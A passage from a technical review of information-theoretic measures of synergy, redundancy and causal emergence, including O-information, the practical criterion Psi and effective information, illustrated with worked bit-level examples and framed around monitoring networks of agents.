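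Looking at subgroups doesn't help if the same agents carry both redundant and synergistic information. In one of Griffith and Koch's examples, two agents hold two bits each. Their first bits are identical, their second bits are independent, and the target consists of the shared bit and the XOR of the other two. The agents therefore carry one bit of redundancy and one bit of synergy about the target, so the O-information of the two agents and the target is zero.

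O-information also describes a single moment. For systems that change over time there is a dynamical version, which *Cross-order induced behaviors in contagion dynamics on higher-order networks* (2026) applies to spreading processes. The analyst picks one agent as the target and calculates T, the information that the other agents' present states add about its next state, beyond what its own present state already gives. With n other agents,

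dΩ = (1 − n) T(all) + Σ T(all but i).

If the target's next bit is the XOR of two other agents' bits, T is 1 for the pair and 0 for each agent alone, so dΩ = −1 + 0 + 0 = −1. If the two agents hold the same bit and the target copies it, T is 1 for the pair and 1 for each agent alone, so dΩ = −1 + 1 + 1 = +1.

### The whole-minus-sum index

An older index keeps the target and puts "more than the sum of its parts" directly into a formula:

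WMS = I(X₁,…,Xₙ;Y) − Σ I(Xᵢ;Y).

For two agents, this measure equals synergy minus redundancy, as in the previous section. Neuroscientists often reverse its sign and call it the redundancy–synergy index.

The index becomes hard to interpret with three or more agents. If k agents each carry the same bit about the target, that bit is counted once in the whole and k times in the sum, so it lowers the index by k − 1. A synergistic bit raises the index by only 1, however many agents it takes to produce it.

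If we add agents that hold only the shared bit to Griffith and Koch's example, the group still carries 2 bits about the target and each agent carries 1, so WMS = 2 − n for n agents. The score falls from 0 for two agents to −1 for three and −8 for ten, even though the synergy between the original two agents stays at 1 bit.

Griffith and Koch conclude that the saying "more than the sum of its parts" should be "more than the *union* of its parts", because a union counts duplicate information only once. They estimate the union as the least information the whole could carry about the target if each agent's own relation to the target stayed the same. Computing this requires a numerical search over joint distributions, so their measure is much less simple than the index.

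If no term in the decomposition is negative, a positive WMS guarantees some synergy. A negative WMS guarantees some redundancy but doesn't rule out synergy, so WMS is a lower bound on synergy that gets looser as the agents share more information. WMS doesn't always fall as a group grows (the parity of n fair bits scores +1 for any n), but agents that run on the same language model or read the same message history probably share a great deal. Ψ, the practical criterion for causal emergence, has the same form and therefore the same weakness.

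### Averages that every decomposition agrees on

Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues (2025), in *Shannon invariants*, explain what the index does measure. A Shannon invariant is a combination of decomposition pieces that entropies alone determine, so it has the same value under every redundancy function that satisfies the PID equations. They propose two such quantities. The average degree of redundancy is the number of agents from whom a typical bit about the target is separately available:

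r̄ = Σ I(Xᵢ;Y) / I(X₁,…,Xₙ;Y).

The average degree of vulnerability is the number of agents whose loss would make a typical bit unavailable:

v̄ = Σ I(Xᵢ;Y|X₋ᵢ) / I(X₁,…,Xₙ;Y).

Two agents who both hold the answer have r̄ = 2 and v̄ = 0, while two agents who each hold one input of an XOR have r̄ = 0 and v̄ = 2. The whole-minus-sum index equals (1 − r̄) times the total information, so its sign shows only whether r̄ is below or above 1.

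In the growing group, r̄ is n/2, which reaches 5 for ten agents. But v̄ stays at 1, because no single agent is needed for the shared bit, and the same two agents are always needed for the XOR bit. Reporting v̄ alongside the index would therefore show that adding agents doesn't make those two any less necessary.

A group can have synergy even when v̄ is low. If any two of three agents can work out an answer that none of them has alone, the answer is synergistic, but the group can still work it out after losing any one agent, so r̄ and v̄ are both 0.

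These averages can also hide a mixture of synergy and redundancy. Gutknecht and colleagues describe four agents and a two-bit target. The first bit is the XOR of two bits held by two different agents, and the other two agents both hold the second bit. Both averages equal 1, as they would if two agents each held a different bit of the target, with no redundancy or synergy. Calculating the averages separately for each pair reveals the difference, but the analyst has to know which pairs to try.

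### One family of measures

Rosas, Gutknecht and colleagues (2024), in *Characterising high-order interdependence via entropic conjugation*, show how the target-free measures are related. Let uₖ be the average mutual information between two agents for someone who already knows k − 1 of the others. So u₁ is the average over plain pairs, u₂ conditions on a third agent, and so on up to uₙ₋₁. Any measure that is a weighted sum of entropies, treats all agents alike and equals zero for independent agents is also a weighted sum of the uₖ. The measures differ only in their weights:

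| Measure | Weight on uₖ |
|---|---|
| Total correlation | n − k |
| Dual total correlation | k |
| O-information | n − 2k |
| S-information | n |

For three agents, Ω = u₁ − u₂ and S = 3(u₁ + u₂). Three copies of a bit have u₁ = 1 and u₂ = 0, while the XOR triple has u₁ = 0 and u₂ = 1.

Total correlation gives more weight to dependence visible in small subgroups, while dual total correlation gives more weight to dependence visible only in large ones. O-information weights the two kinds of dependence equally but with opposite signs, and S-information weights them equally with the same sign. The weights also explain why interaction information gives three copies of a target the same score as three bits whose parity is the target. Its weights alternate in sign, and with an even number of variables (here three sources and a target) they are the same for small and large subgroups, so it can't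 distinguish redundancy from synergy.

A small simulation in the same paper supports reporting Ω and S together. It calculated every uₖ for systems of eight magnetic spins with aligning, conflicting or weak interactions. Two components accounted for nearly all the variation in these values, one resembling the S-information and the other the O-information.

Ω and S also have the advantage of requiring little computation. They use only the entropy of each agent, the entropy of each group that leaves out one agent, and the joint entropy. Ten agents require 21 entropies, compared with 1,023 for the interaction information, which uses every possible subgroup. Rosas, Gutknecht and colleagues prove that Ω and S are the only evenly weighted measures, up to scaling, whose computation grows in proportion to the number of agents. The averages r̄ and v̄ require similarly little computation. Gutknecht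 and colleagues calculated them for the information flowing into each of 62 brain regions from the other 61, using recordings from 54 people and a linear approximation.

Even a short list of entropies can be hard to estimate. Eleven of the 21 involve nine or ten agents at once, and if each of ten agents has ten possible actions, the group has ten billion joint states.

### What a negative score means in a large group

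*Statistical Dark Matter* (Liardi, Rosas and colleagues, 2026) proves that a large system picked at random should be expected to have negative O-information, so a negative value is not in itself a sign of organisation. The average O-information of randomly drawn joint distributions falls without limit as the number of variables grows. If every distribution over binary variables is equally likely, the paper's formula gives an average of about −1.6 bits for ten agents, and each further agent lowers it by about 0.28 bits. With eight Gaussian variables, it took more than 1,000 draws to find one system with positive O-information.

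The two popular indices can therefore mislead in opposite directions. Whole-minus-sum falls towards "redundant" as members share more information, while O-information falls towards "synergistic" as a random system grows. Real groups aren't random distributions, though, and Liardi and colleagues say nobody yet knows whether large real systems show the same tendency.

Who reads whose messages also affects the sign of the O-information, Ω. Liardi and colleagues prove that Ω is never negative when each variable depends directly on at most one other. This covers a chain of agents in which each reads only the previous agent's message, and a manager that broadcasts to workers who don't otherwise interact. If independent agents all report to one coordinator, Ω is never positive. For example, if three agents vote at random and a coordinator records the majority, Ω for the four of them is −0.5 bits,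 although the coordinator only counts votes. A negative score in a group like this may reflect little more than the reporting structure.

### Averaging over pairs and triples

Riedl and Rosas also list the option of decomposing every pair or triple of agents and combining the results. Ten agents form only 45 pairs and 120 triples. This method keeps redundancy and synergy separate, but it misses any synergy that requires more agents than each subset contains.

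Combining the pairwise scores also creates problems, because their average mostly reflects how many pairs could produce the answer. Suppose two of the ten agents each hold one input bit of an XOR and the other eight know nothing relevant. One pair has 1 bit of synergy and the other 44 have none, so the mean is 0.02 bits and the median is 0. If five agents hold one input bit and five hold the other, 25 pairs have 1 bit each, so the mean is 0.56 bits and the median is 1 bit. The group as a whole has the same 1 bit of information about the answer in both cases.

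Pairwise scores also don't account for what the rest of the group knows. If a coordinator already has the answer, the two XOR agents still have 1 bit of synergy as a pair. Gutknecht and colleagues make this point about artificial neurons, whose average pairwise synergy can be high even when the rest of the layer holds all the same information.

Statistical models built from pairwise relationships lose synergy as well. Liardi and colleagues generated data with dependencies among three or more variables, then fitted models that allow only pairwise interactions. The fitted models matched the original averages and covariances to within about 1%, but their O-information was consistently higher and their S-information lower. This means total dependence fell and the balance shifted towards redundancy, so the models most likely lost synergy. The loss was greater in larger systems.

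Searching for particular subgroups avoids the dilution that comes with averaging. Varley, Pope and colleagues (2023) used O-information this way in *Multivariate information theory uncovers synergistic subsystems of the human cerebral cortex* and found synergistic groups of regions throughout the brain. The usual maps of pairwise connections can miss these groups. Ten agents have 968 subgroups of three or more, few enough to check them all but enough that some will look strongly synergistic by chance.

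## Causal emergence as information about the future that no part holds

The O-information and related measures mostly describe how agents depend on one another at a single moment. Someone overseeing a network of agents also wants to know what it will do next, and whether watching the agents one at a time is enough to predict it. In *Reconciling emergences*, Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020) built a theory of emergence around this kind of prediction. They call it causal emergence, a name Erik Hoel and colleagues had already given to a different theory, the effective-information version. The theory described here is the decomposition version, which relies on partial information decomposition.

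### A group property that predicts more than any member does

The theory compares individual agents with a macro variable V, a quantity computed from all of them, such as the sum of their guesses. V must depend only on the group's present state, possibly with some random noise, a relation philosophers call supervenience. Someone who knows every agent's present state therefore learns nothing more about the future from V. The sum of the current guesses meets this condition, but a running average over the last ten rounds usually doesn't, because it contains information about earlier rounds that the present guesses may lack.

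Without this condition, the outdoor temperature would count as an emergent property of any group of agents, because today's temperature predicts tomorrow's and no agent's message does.

V is causally emergent if it has unique information about the group's future, which means information that no single agent's present state provides. If X is the group's present state and a prime marks a value after the chosen lag, the condition is

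Un(V;X′|X) > 0.

Here "unique" means that V carries information about the future that no single agent carries. The agents' joint state already contains all of V's information about the future, so V can never predict it better than all the agents taken together.

Emergence has long seemed paradoxical to philosophers because, if the members of a group completely fix a group property V, it is unclear how V can have any influence of its own. The philosopher Mark Bedau described the idea as "uncomfortably like magic". Rosas and colleagues avoid the paradox by defining emergence in terms of what V predicts over time, compared with what each member predicts, which is a separate question from whether the members fix V at a given moment.

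A simple example uses random bits whose parity stays the same from round to round. Suppose agents A and B each post a bit in every round, choosing their first bits by coin toss. If their bits match, the next pair is equally likely to be 00 or 11, and if they differ, 01 or 10. V is the parity, meaning whether the bits differ.

Over many runs with random starts, V has 1 bit of entropy and perfectly predicts its own next value, so I(V;V′) = 1. Neither A's bit nor B's bit alone provides any information about V′. Together, the two bits predict how the agents' next bits will be related, but not what either agent will post, because each agent's next bit is still a fair coin toss.

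V carries 0.53 bits about its next value if the parity persists 90% of the time, and none if it persists half the time. With ten agents and perfect persistence, V still carries 1 bit, but someone who knew nine of the ten bits could predict the next parity no better than chance.

In a stricter form of the theory, V is emergent of order k if it has information about the future that no set of k or fewer agents has. The parity of ten bits is emergent up to order 9, the highest order possible for ten agents. *Greater than the parts* (Mediano, Rosas and colleagues, 2022) reports that most applications use order 1. A typical finding of emergence therefore leaves open whether some pair of agents has the information.

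### Where the information goes

V's unique information may be about a particular agent's future or only about the group's. Rosas and colleagues call it downward causation when V predicts the future of an individual part better than any single part does. This happens in the earlier two-agent system, where A posts the XOR of the previous round's bits and B always tosses a new coin. Whether the two current bits differ determines A's next post, but neither bit alone predicts it.

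Causal decoupling occurs when V has unique information about its own future that can't be found in any individual part, now or later. The persistent parity is a pure example. Rosas and colleagues compare such a property to a "statistical ghost" because it sustains itself without any individual part affecting it or being affected by it. A system can show both downward causation and causal decoupling.

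Ordinary partial information decomposition can't separate the two, because it splits up the sources but treats the group's future as one target. Mediano, Rosas and colleagues (2021), in *Towards an extended taxonomy of information dynamics via Integrated Information Decomposition*, split the future as well. Information that is redundant, unique to A, unique to B or synergistic now can take any of the same four forms later, which makes 16 pieces for two agents. They sort the pieces into six types:

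| Now ↓ / Later → | Redundant | Unique to A | Unique to B | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant | storage | erasure | erasure | upward causation |
| Unique to A | copy | storage | transfer | upward causation |
| Unique to B | copy | transfer | storage | upward causation |
| Synergistic | downward causation | downward causation | downward causation | storage (causal decoupling) |

Shannon's theory and ordinary decomposition supply 15 equations for these 16 pieces. The sixteenth equation comes from a "double-redundancy" function, a formula for information that both agents carry now and both will carry later. Researchers disagree about redundancy functions, and those disagreements apply to this method too.

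The finer split distinguishes systems that look the same under simpler scores. *Toward a unified taxonomy of information dynamics via Integrated Information Decomposition* (Mediano, Rosas and colleagues, 2025) compares three pairs of bits. In one, B repeats A's last bit while A tosses a new coin. The other two are the system in which A posts the XOR and the system with persistent parity. In all three, the pair's present state carries 1 bit of information about its next state, and neither agent's bit predicts that agent's own next bit. An older measure of "integrated information", which subtracts these individual predictions from the total, is therefore 1 bit for all three. The finer split classifies that bit as transfer in the copying system, downward causation in the XOR system and causal decoupling in the parity system.

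The same analysis applies to transfer entropy, a common measure of influence between agents. The transfer entropy from A to B is the information that A's present state adds about B's next state, beyond what B's present state provides. Mediano and colleagues show that it combines four of the 16 pieces, only one of which is information moving from A alone to B alone. In recordings from 40 healthy people, transfer entropy was higher from breathing to heart rate than the other way round. Most of this came from synergy between the two signals, and the pure transfer piece did not differ significantly between directions.

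Transfer entropy can also miss a dependence completely. It is zero in both directions for the parity system, so an influence map based on it would show the two agents as unconnected.

### Three tests that need no redundancy function

Estimating unique information directly is difficult for large groups, so Rosas and colleagues derived three quantities that use only ordinary mutual information. The main one is the practical criterion, Ψ:

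Ψ = I(V;V′) − Σ I(Xᵢ;V′).

It takes the macro variable's information about its own future and subtracts what each agent's present state provides about that future. Its two companions look at what V predicts about individual agents:

Δ = maxⱼ [I(V;Xⱼ′) − Σ I(Xᵢ;Xⱼ′)]

Γ = maxⱼ I(V;Xⱼ′).

To calculate Δ, we start with how much V predicts about agent j's next state and subtract the sum of what each agent's present state predicts about it on its own. We do this for every agent j, and Δ is the largest result. Γ is the most that V predicts about any one agent's next state.

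If Ψ is positive, V is causally emergent. If Δ is positive, V shows downward causation. If Ψ is positive and Γ is zero, V shows causal decoupling. Each of these conditions is sufficient but not necessary, and Γ means little on its own. In the three example systems, with V as whether the two bits differ, the values in bits are:

| System | Ψ | Δ | Γ | Synergy about the joint future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
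| B repeats A's last bit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A posts the XOR, B tosses a coin | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The parity persists | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The middle row shows why it helps to calculate more than Ψ. V completely determines A's next bit but carries no information about its own next value, because B's new coin toss randomizes the parity. Ψ is therefore zero even though V is emergent, and only Δ detects the emergence.

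These tests are practical for large groups. With ten agents, Ψ requires only eleven mutual informations, each between V′ and one other variable. In *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out that the test is only a sufficient condition and that someone has to supply V in advance. Riedl and Rosas cite more recent work that learns V from data by using Ψ as a training objective.

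Emergence can be present even when Ψ is negative, because shared information lowers Ψ just as it lowers the whole-minus-sum index. Suppose all ten agents in a parity group also hold the same second bit, which is random at the start of a run and never changes. Let V consist of this shared bit and the parity. V carries 2 bits about its own future and each agent carries 1, so Ψ = 2 − 10 = −8, but V still predicts the future parity, which no agent can do alone.

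### Emergence capacity

Rosas and colleagues also prove a result that doesn't depend on choosing V. A system has some emergent macro variable if and only if its parts have synergy about their joint future. The amount of this synergy is the system's emergence capacity:

Syn(X₁,…,Xₙ;X′) > 0.

No macro variable can have more unique information about the future than the system's emergence capacity. In the 16-piece table, this capacity is the sum of the bottom row, so it divides exactly into downward causation and causal decoupling.

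Emergence capacity is useful when nobody knows which group property to examine, but it requires a redundancy function and becomes very hard to calculate as groups grow. The common shortcut is to take the median over all pairs of agents, but like other pairwise scores, it misses information that only larger groups carry. If ten agents preserve the parity of their bits, every pair has a capacity of zero, although the whole group has a capacity of 1 bit.

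The choice of redundancy function can determine whether a system has any emergence capacity. Suppose A and B each pick a random bit at the start of a run and repeat it forever, without contact. This is the two-bit copy again, so minimum mutual information (MMI) gives an emergence capacity of 1 bit and BROJA gives zero.

Here Ψ agrees with MMI. Whether the two bits differ never changes during a run, and neither bit alone predicts it, so Ψ is 1 bit for that macro variable. Rosas and colleagues say that a positive Ψ is valid for any decomposition with a few basic properties, so BROJA must lack at least one of them. The positive Ψ also means that a group can be "causally emergent" without its members interacting. Liardi, Sas and colleagues (2025), in *Simple physical systems as a reference for multivariate information dynamics*, likewise found that unconnected random walkers can count as emergent,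 and suggest calling such systems "statistically autonomous" instead.

### The first applications

In 2020, Rosas and colleagues tested Ψ on three systems, including the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on or off depending on how many of their neighbours are on. Some patterns of cells, known as particles, hold together over time. The researchers set two particles on a collision course on a 15 × 15 grid, ran the rule for 1,000 steps, and used the types of particle present as V. V's information about its own future was 0.99 and Ψ was 0.58, so the information that the 225 cells separately held about V's future added up to about 0.41. Γ was 0.009, which the researchers took as a sign of causal decoupling.

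Rosas and colleagues also simulated flocks of ten "boids", artificial birds that steer towards the flock's centre, away from their nearest neighbour, and in the same direction as those around them. V was the position of the flock's centre. Ψ was positive only when the tendency to avoid neighbours was moderate. With strong avoidance, the boids scattered and the centre became hard to predict. With no avoidance, they circled a slow-moving centre whose position was easy to predict from its previous position, but the information that each boid separately gave about the centre's future added up to more than the centre itself gave. They suspected that Ψ was not positive in this second case because redundancy was high, rather than because synergy was low.

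The third system was the brain of a macaque reaching for things, recorded through 64 electrodes. The researchers trained a model to estimate the macaque's wrist position from the electrode signals and used the estimate as V. They couldn't use the actual wrist position because the electrodes miss some of the brain activity that controls it. Ψ was 1.275 at a lag of 8 milliseconds and stayed positive up to about 0.2 seconds. When they trained the model on shuffled wrist positions, Ψ was significantly lower.

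### Correcting for double-counted redundancy

Ψ subtracts anything that all n agents know n times, when once would be enough. Sas, Rosas and colleagues (2026), in *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems*, add the excess back in stages. The first correction deals with information that every agent has:

Ψ₁ = Ψ + (n − 1) Red(X₁,…,Xₙ;V′).

In the group of ten agents with a shared bit and a persistent parity, Ψ is −8 bits and the redundancy is 1 bit. The correction adds 9 bits, so Ψ₁ is 1 bit, which is the information about the parity.

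The second stage adds back information shared by groups of n − 1 agents, which Ψ subtracts n − 1 times:

Ψ₂ = Ψ + (n − 2) Σ Red(X₋ᵢ;V′) + [n − 1 − n(n − 2)] Red(X₁,…,Xₙ;V′).

X₋ᵢ means every agent except i. The agents in each of these n smaller groups also share whatever all n agents share, so the sum counts that information n times, and the last term corrects for this. The process continues through smaller and smaller groups until, after n − 1 stages, the formula subtracts exactly once all the information that individual agents hold, however many of them hold it.

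Sas and colleagues use MMI as the redundancy function, which makes the full correction surprisingly simple. Because MMI counts everything a less informative agent knows as redundant, the agents' separate contributions together amount to whatever the best-informed agent knows, and the fully corrected score is

Ψ_full = I(V;V′) − maxᵢ I(Xᵢ;V′).

The group property now only has to predict its own future better than the best single agent does, rather than better than all the agents' contributions added together.

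The researchers applied the correction to the same boid model, with ten boids and 20 simulations for each level of avoidance. They also used six recordings of schools of ten ayu, a small Japanese fish, swimming in a shallow tank. Each recording had 10,000 time steps at 20 frames per second. V was the centre of the flock or school, and the lag was one step. The table gives mean scores, with standard deviations in brackets.

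| Group | Original Ψ | After the first correction |
|---|---|---|
| Boids, no avoidance | −1.39 (1.65) | 0.66 (0.21) |
| Boids, moderate avoidance | 0.63 (0.08) | 0.78 (0.08) |
| Boids, high avoidance | 0.34 (0.05) | almost unchanged |
| Schools of fish | −0.01 (0.14) | 0.98 (0.19) |

The correction changes the result for the circling boids and the fish from "no evidence of emergence" to "emergent". The members of both groups move in very similar ways, so the uncorrected Ψ subtracted a lot of shared information many times. Sas and colleagues also calculated Δ for the fish, which was −1.28 before the correction and −1.10 after it. A negative Δ is as inconclusive as a negative Ψ, so it does not justify their conclusion that the schools show no downward causation.

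After the first correction, the moderate flocks still score 0.12 higher than the circling ones. This gap is much smaller than the standard deviation among the circling flocks, so even small further corrections could close it. The full correction reverses the order, and the score is then highest with no avoidance and falls steadily as avoidance increases.

This reversal undermines an appealing result from 2020, in which Ψ seemed to peak for the flocks that people find most interesting, those that are neither rigid nor random. The peak now appears to have come from the penalty for redundancy. Without that penalty, more ordered flocks score higher, because the centre of a circling flock is easy to predict from its own past and harder to predict from any single boid.

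The circling flock may really be the most emergent, since circling is also something the boids do together. Sas and colleagues describe it as emergence driven by redundancy, but want to see more parameter settings and kinds of movement before drawing a firm conclusion. If so, a high score is not evidence of flexible coordination, and a team of AI agents that repeats a fixed routine could outscore one that adapts to its circumstances. The sign of the corrected score doesn't distinguish flexible coordination either, because it is positive for all three kinds of flock, including the one whose movement is almost random.

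The correction also needs a redundancy function, and one of Ψ's main advantages is that it doesn't. MMI can add back too much redundancy. For the two agents who never interact and each repeat their own bit, with V now consisting of both bits, Ψ is 2 − 1 − 1 = 0. The MMI correction raises this to 1, while the BROJA correction leaves it at 0.

If no piece of the decomposition is negative, the original Ψ assumes the least possible overlap between agents and the fully corrected MMI score assumes the most, so reporting both would give a range. For the circling boids, the range runs from −1.39 to somewhere above 0.66, so one can conclude little from the data about how emergent the flock is without a reason to prefer a particular redundancy function.

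### Prediction, causes and mechanisms

Despite the theory's name, these scores usually measure prediction. They depend only on how often each present state occurs together with each future state. If researchers merely observe a group, a positive Ψ means that V helps to predict the future, which is causation only in Clive Granger's weak sense. Mediano and colleagues argue that the same formulas can support a stronger causal reading if researchers set the group's state themselves and record what follows, provided some further conditions hold. They add that the two readings agree when researchers have measured every relevant variable. In a network of agents, those variables would include any shared documents, tools and instructions.

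*Causal Emergence 2.0* (2025), which develops the rival effective-information theory, objects to any use of mutual information, arguing that whether one thing causes another shouldn't depend on which states are common in the data. In a ring of elements that each copy the previous one, for example, every element fully determines the next, but the mutual information depends on how varied the starting states are.

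The persistent parity has the same problem. Across many runs with random starts, Ψ is 1 bit. In one long run, the parity never changes, so V has no entropy and Ψ is zero, even though the rule is the same. Liardi and colleagues make a similar point about a signal that flips between two values. The mutual information between its first and later values can fall because the signal flips more often, or because its first value varies less from run to run.

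A high score also doesn't show that agents interact in groups of three or more. Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling high-order mechanisms and high-order behaviours in complex systems*, distinguish the rules that generate a system's behaviour from the statistical patterns in that behaviour. A high-order mechanism is a rule that involves several parts jointly and can't be broken down into pairwise rules. High-order behaviour, a pattern that shows up in the whole but not in the parts, can occur without such a mechanism.

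One example uses three magnetic spins that each tend to point opposite to the other two. We can replace the spins with agents who each try to give a different yes/no answer from the others. They can't all succeed, because at least two answers must match. Suppose the six combinations in which exactly two match are equally likely. The total correlation is then 0.415 bits, but each pair shares only 0.082 bits, or 0.245 bits across the three pairs. The O-information is −0.17 bits, so synergy dominates, although each rule involves only two agents.

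Pérez-Reche (2026), in *Higher-Order Interactions in Complex Systems*, reviews other ways this can happen. Parts that respond separately to a shared environment or hidden variable can show high-order dependence when nobody records that variable. Slow sampling can also make a series of pairwise interactions look like one group interaction. For example, if agents exchange several private messages within a round but the log records only their final answers, a chain of two-way conversations could look like a joint decision. Pérez-Reche concludes that identifying the mechanism requires further assumptions, sufficiently detailed data on the dynamics, or interventions.

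*Synergistic signatures of group mechanisms in higher-order systems* (2024) found that the synergy in a system depends in a complicated, non-linear way on the balance between its pairwise and group mechanisms. More synergy therefore doesn't necessarily mean stronger group interaction.

Even the persistent parity, the theory's purest case of causal decoupling, would probably have an ordinary explanation in a network of agents. If A and B each saw only the previous round's posts and then tossed their own coins, they couldn't keep the parity fixed. Something has to coordinate the new bits within the round, such as a private message or a shared random number. An investigator could look for it by logging every message with a timestamp, or by changing one agent's bit partway through a round and checking whether the other agent's bit changes too.

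## Causal emergence as a gain from coarse-graining

The older theory of causal emergence, based on effective information, measures a system by intervening on it. An experimenter sets the system's state at random, lets the system run for one step and records what follows. Erik Hoel, Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi introduced the theory in a 2013 paper, which Hoel (2016) reprints in *Brain Organization and Information Integration*. They asked whether a coarse description of a system, one that ignores some differences between its states, can have stronger causal relationships than the full description. The theory therefore compares two descriptions of the whole system, rather than the whole with its members.

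### Effective information

Suppose two agents each post a bit in every round, so the pair has four possible states. If both post a 1, they do so again in every later round. From any other state, the pair moves to 00, 01 or 10 with equal probability. A transition table lists the probability of each next state:

| Now ↓ / Next → | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
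| 01 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 10 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Effective information (EI) is the mutual information between the present state and the next one when the experimenter puts the system into each of its N states equally often. If pᵢⱼ is the probability of moving from state i to state j, and p̄ⱼ is the average of column j, then

EI = (1/N) Σ pᵢⱼ log₂(pᵢⱼ/p̄ⱼ).

Every column in the example averages 1/4. Knowing that the pair is at 00, 01 or 10 raises the probability of each possible next state from 1/4 to 1/3, which gives log₂(4/3) = 0.415 bits. Knowing that the pair is at 11 makes the next state certain, which gives 2 bits. The effective information is the average, (3 × 0.415 + 2)/4 = 0.811 bits.

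Effective information is calculated by choosing the starting state at random, as in a randomised trial, so it depends only on the transition table and not on which states the system usually visits. For the pair of agents whose parity persists, Ψ falls from 1 bit to zero when estimated from a single long run, but effective information is still 1 bit.

Effective information splits into two coefficients and a size term:

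determinism = 1 − H(X′|X)/log₂N

degeneracy = 1 − H(X′)/log₂N

EI = (determinism − degeneracy) × log₂N.

Determinism is 1 if each state has only one possible successor, and 0 if the next state is completely random. Degeneracy is high if many states lead to the same successor, so knowing the successor reveals little about the previous state. A system's effectiveness is its determinism minus its degeneracy.

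In the example, determinism is 0.406 and degeneracy is 0, so EI = 0.406 × 2 = 0.811 bits. If we change the rule so that 00, 01 and 10 all lead to 00, determinism rises to 1 and degeneracy to 0.594, so EI is still 0.811 bits. The change removes the noise, but a result of 00 could have come from any of the three states.

The size term makes effective information higher when control is finer. Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, compares a two-position switch that controls a light bulb with a dial that sets a bulb to any of 256 levels of brightness. Both work perfectly, but the switch has 1 bit of effective information and the dial has 8.

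### Merging three states into one

We can merge 00, 01 and 10 into a single state, "off", and call 11 "on". Off always leads to off, and on always leads to on. The experimenter sets each of the two states half the time, and sets "off" by picking one of its three members at random. The effective information is 1 bit, a gain of 1 − 0.811 = 0.189 bits over the full description. This gain is causal emergence in the effective-information sense. It arises because merging halves the size term, from 2 to 1, but more than doubles effectiveness, from 0.406 to 1.

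The gain can be much larger in bigger groups. If ten agents follow the same kind of rule, in which the state with all ten at 1 persists and the other 1,023 states mix at random among themselves, the full description has 0.011 bits of effective information and the on/off description has 1 bit. Hoel shows that in systems like this, the effective information of the full description falls towards zero as the number of states grows.

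The 2013 paper found gains in several small simulated systems. In bits:

| System | Full description | Best grouping |
|---|---|---|
| Four noisy AND gates | 1.15 | 1.55 |
| Six noiseless AND gates | 2.43 | 3 |
| Two elements that respond to bursts of two spikes | 1.38 | 2 |
| Nine neuron-like elements in three clusters | 0.59 | 3.51 |

For the noisy gates, 91% of the improvement in effectiveness came from higher determinism. The noiseless gates already had a determinism of 1, so all their improvement came from lower degeneracy. Merging time steps can also help, as in the third system. Its effective information is only 0.16 bits over a single step, because each element needs two steps to receive a burst and two to send one. But a bad grouping can reduce effective information. Yuan and colleagues give a different grouping of the four noisy gates that lowers it from 1.15 bits to 0.18.

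### Searching for the best grouping

Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi calculated the effective information of every permitted grouping and took the highest value. They excluded groupings that reveal which element did what. An experimenter who merges two agents can therefore count how many 1s they posted, but must treat 01 and 10 as the same state.

Searching every grouping soon becomes impractical as the number of states grows. *Engineering Emergence* (Jansma and Hoel, 2025) notes that there are 15 ways to group four states and 4,140 ways to group eight. Four agents with one bit each have 16 states, which can be grouped in more than ten billion ways. Two checks can rule out a gain without a search. No grouping helps if effectiveness is already 1, and no grouping into M states helps if the full description has more than log₂M bits of effective information.

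Researchers can use shortcuts to find a grouping. For networks, Yuan and colleagues describe a greedy algorithm that merges nodes step by step and a faster method that clusters nodes with similar connections. *Neural Information Squeezer for Causal Emergence* (2022) trains a neural network to learn a grouping from data.

Jiang Zhang and colleagues proposed another approach, which avoids the search by using the singular values of the transition table. These numbers measure how strongly one step of the system preserves each of N independent patterns in the starting probabilities. In the four-state example they are 1, 1, 0 and 0. Two patterns survive completely and two vanish, so a description with two states can keep everything that lasts. Zhang and colleagues interpret large singular values as a sign that the process is nearly reversible, meaning one could work out the earlier state from the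 later one.

### Other measures and a revised theory

Comolatti and Hoel (2022), in *Causal Emergence Is Widespread Across Measures of Causation*, tested a dozen measures of causal strength besides effective information, drawn from philosophy, psychology and statistics, and found cases of causal emergence with all of them. This suggests that the gain is not a quirk of the effective information formula. One measure, from the philosopher Ellery Eells, is the probability of an effect given a cause, minus its probability given the alternatives to that cause. In the four-state example, 00 leads to 01 with probability 1/3, and the other three states lead there with an average probability of 2/9, so the causal strength is about 0.11. After merging, "off" leads to "off" with probability 1 and "on" never leads to "off", so the strength is 1.

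This agreement is weaker evidence than a dozen independent confirmations would be, because Comolatti and Hoel themselves show that the measures all combine how sufficient a cause is for its effect with how necessary it is. Merging states also makes the effect easier to produce, since "off" covers three of the four states and 01 is only one.

Hoel later rebuilt the theory on these two ingredients, first in *Causal Emergence 2.0* (2025) and then in the published version, *Quantifying emergent complexity* (Hoel, 2026). The revised theory drops the size term and uses effectiveness as the score, or a similar score based on sufficiency and necessity. It also follows a series of groupings from finest to coarsest, instead of selecting only the best one, and measures the gain from each step.

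In the four-state example, the full description has a score of 0.406. Merging 01 and 10 raises the score to 0.579, and adding 00 to the merged state raises it to 1. The first merger contributes 0.174 of the total gain of 0.594, and the second contributes 0.421. Hoel calls the entropy of these shares the system's emergent complexity, which here is 0.87 bits, close to the maximum of 1 bit for two steps. For two otherwise similar eight-state systems, Hoel found 1.67 bits when most of the gain came at the last step and 2.56 bits when intermediate groupings contributed more. The result depends on which series of groupings the analyst follows, and Hoel acknowledges that nobody has yet worked out how to combine all possible series.

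### Where the extra information comes from

In 2017 the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn't)*, objected that the gain comes from normalisation. A uniform choice among the four states puts the pair in "on" a quarter of the time, while a uniform choice between the two merged states puts it there half the time. If "on" has the same probability in both calculations, the two descriptions have equal information, 0.811 bits when that probability is a quarter and 1 bit when it is half.

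This holds for every system. As long as the two starting distributions match, the full state predicts the future at least as well as the merged state, because anyone who knows the full state can work out the merged one. The gain therefore also vanishes if both calculations use the system's observed distribution. In the ten-agent example the mismatch is extreme, since half the trials in the merged experiment start in a single one of the 1,024 states.

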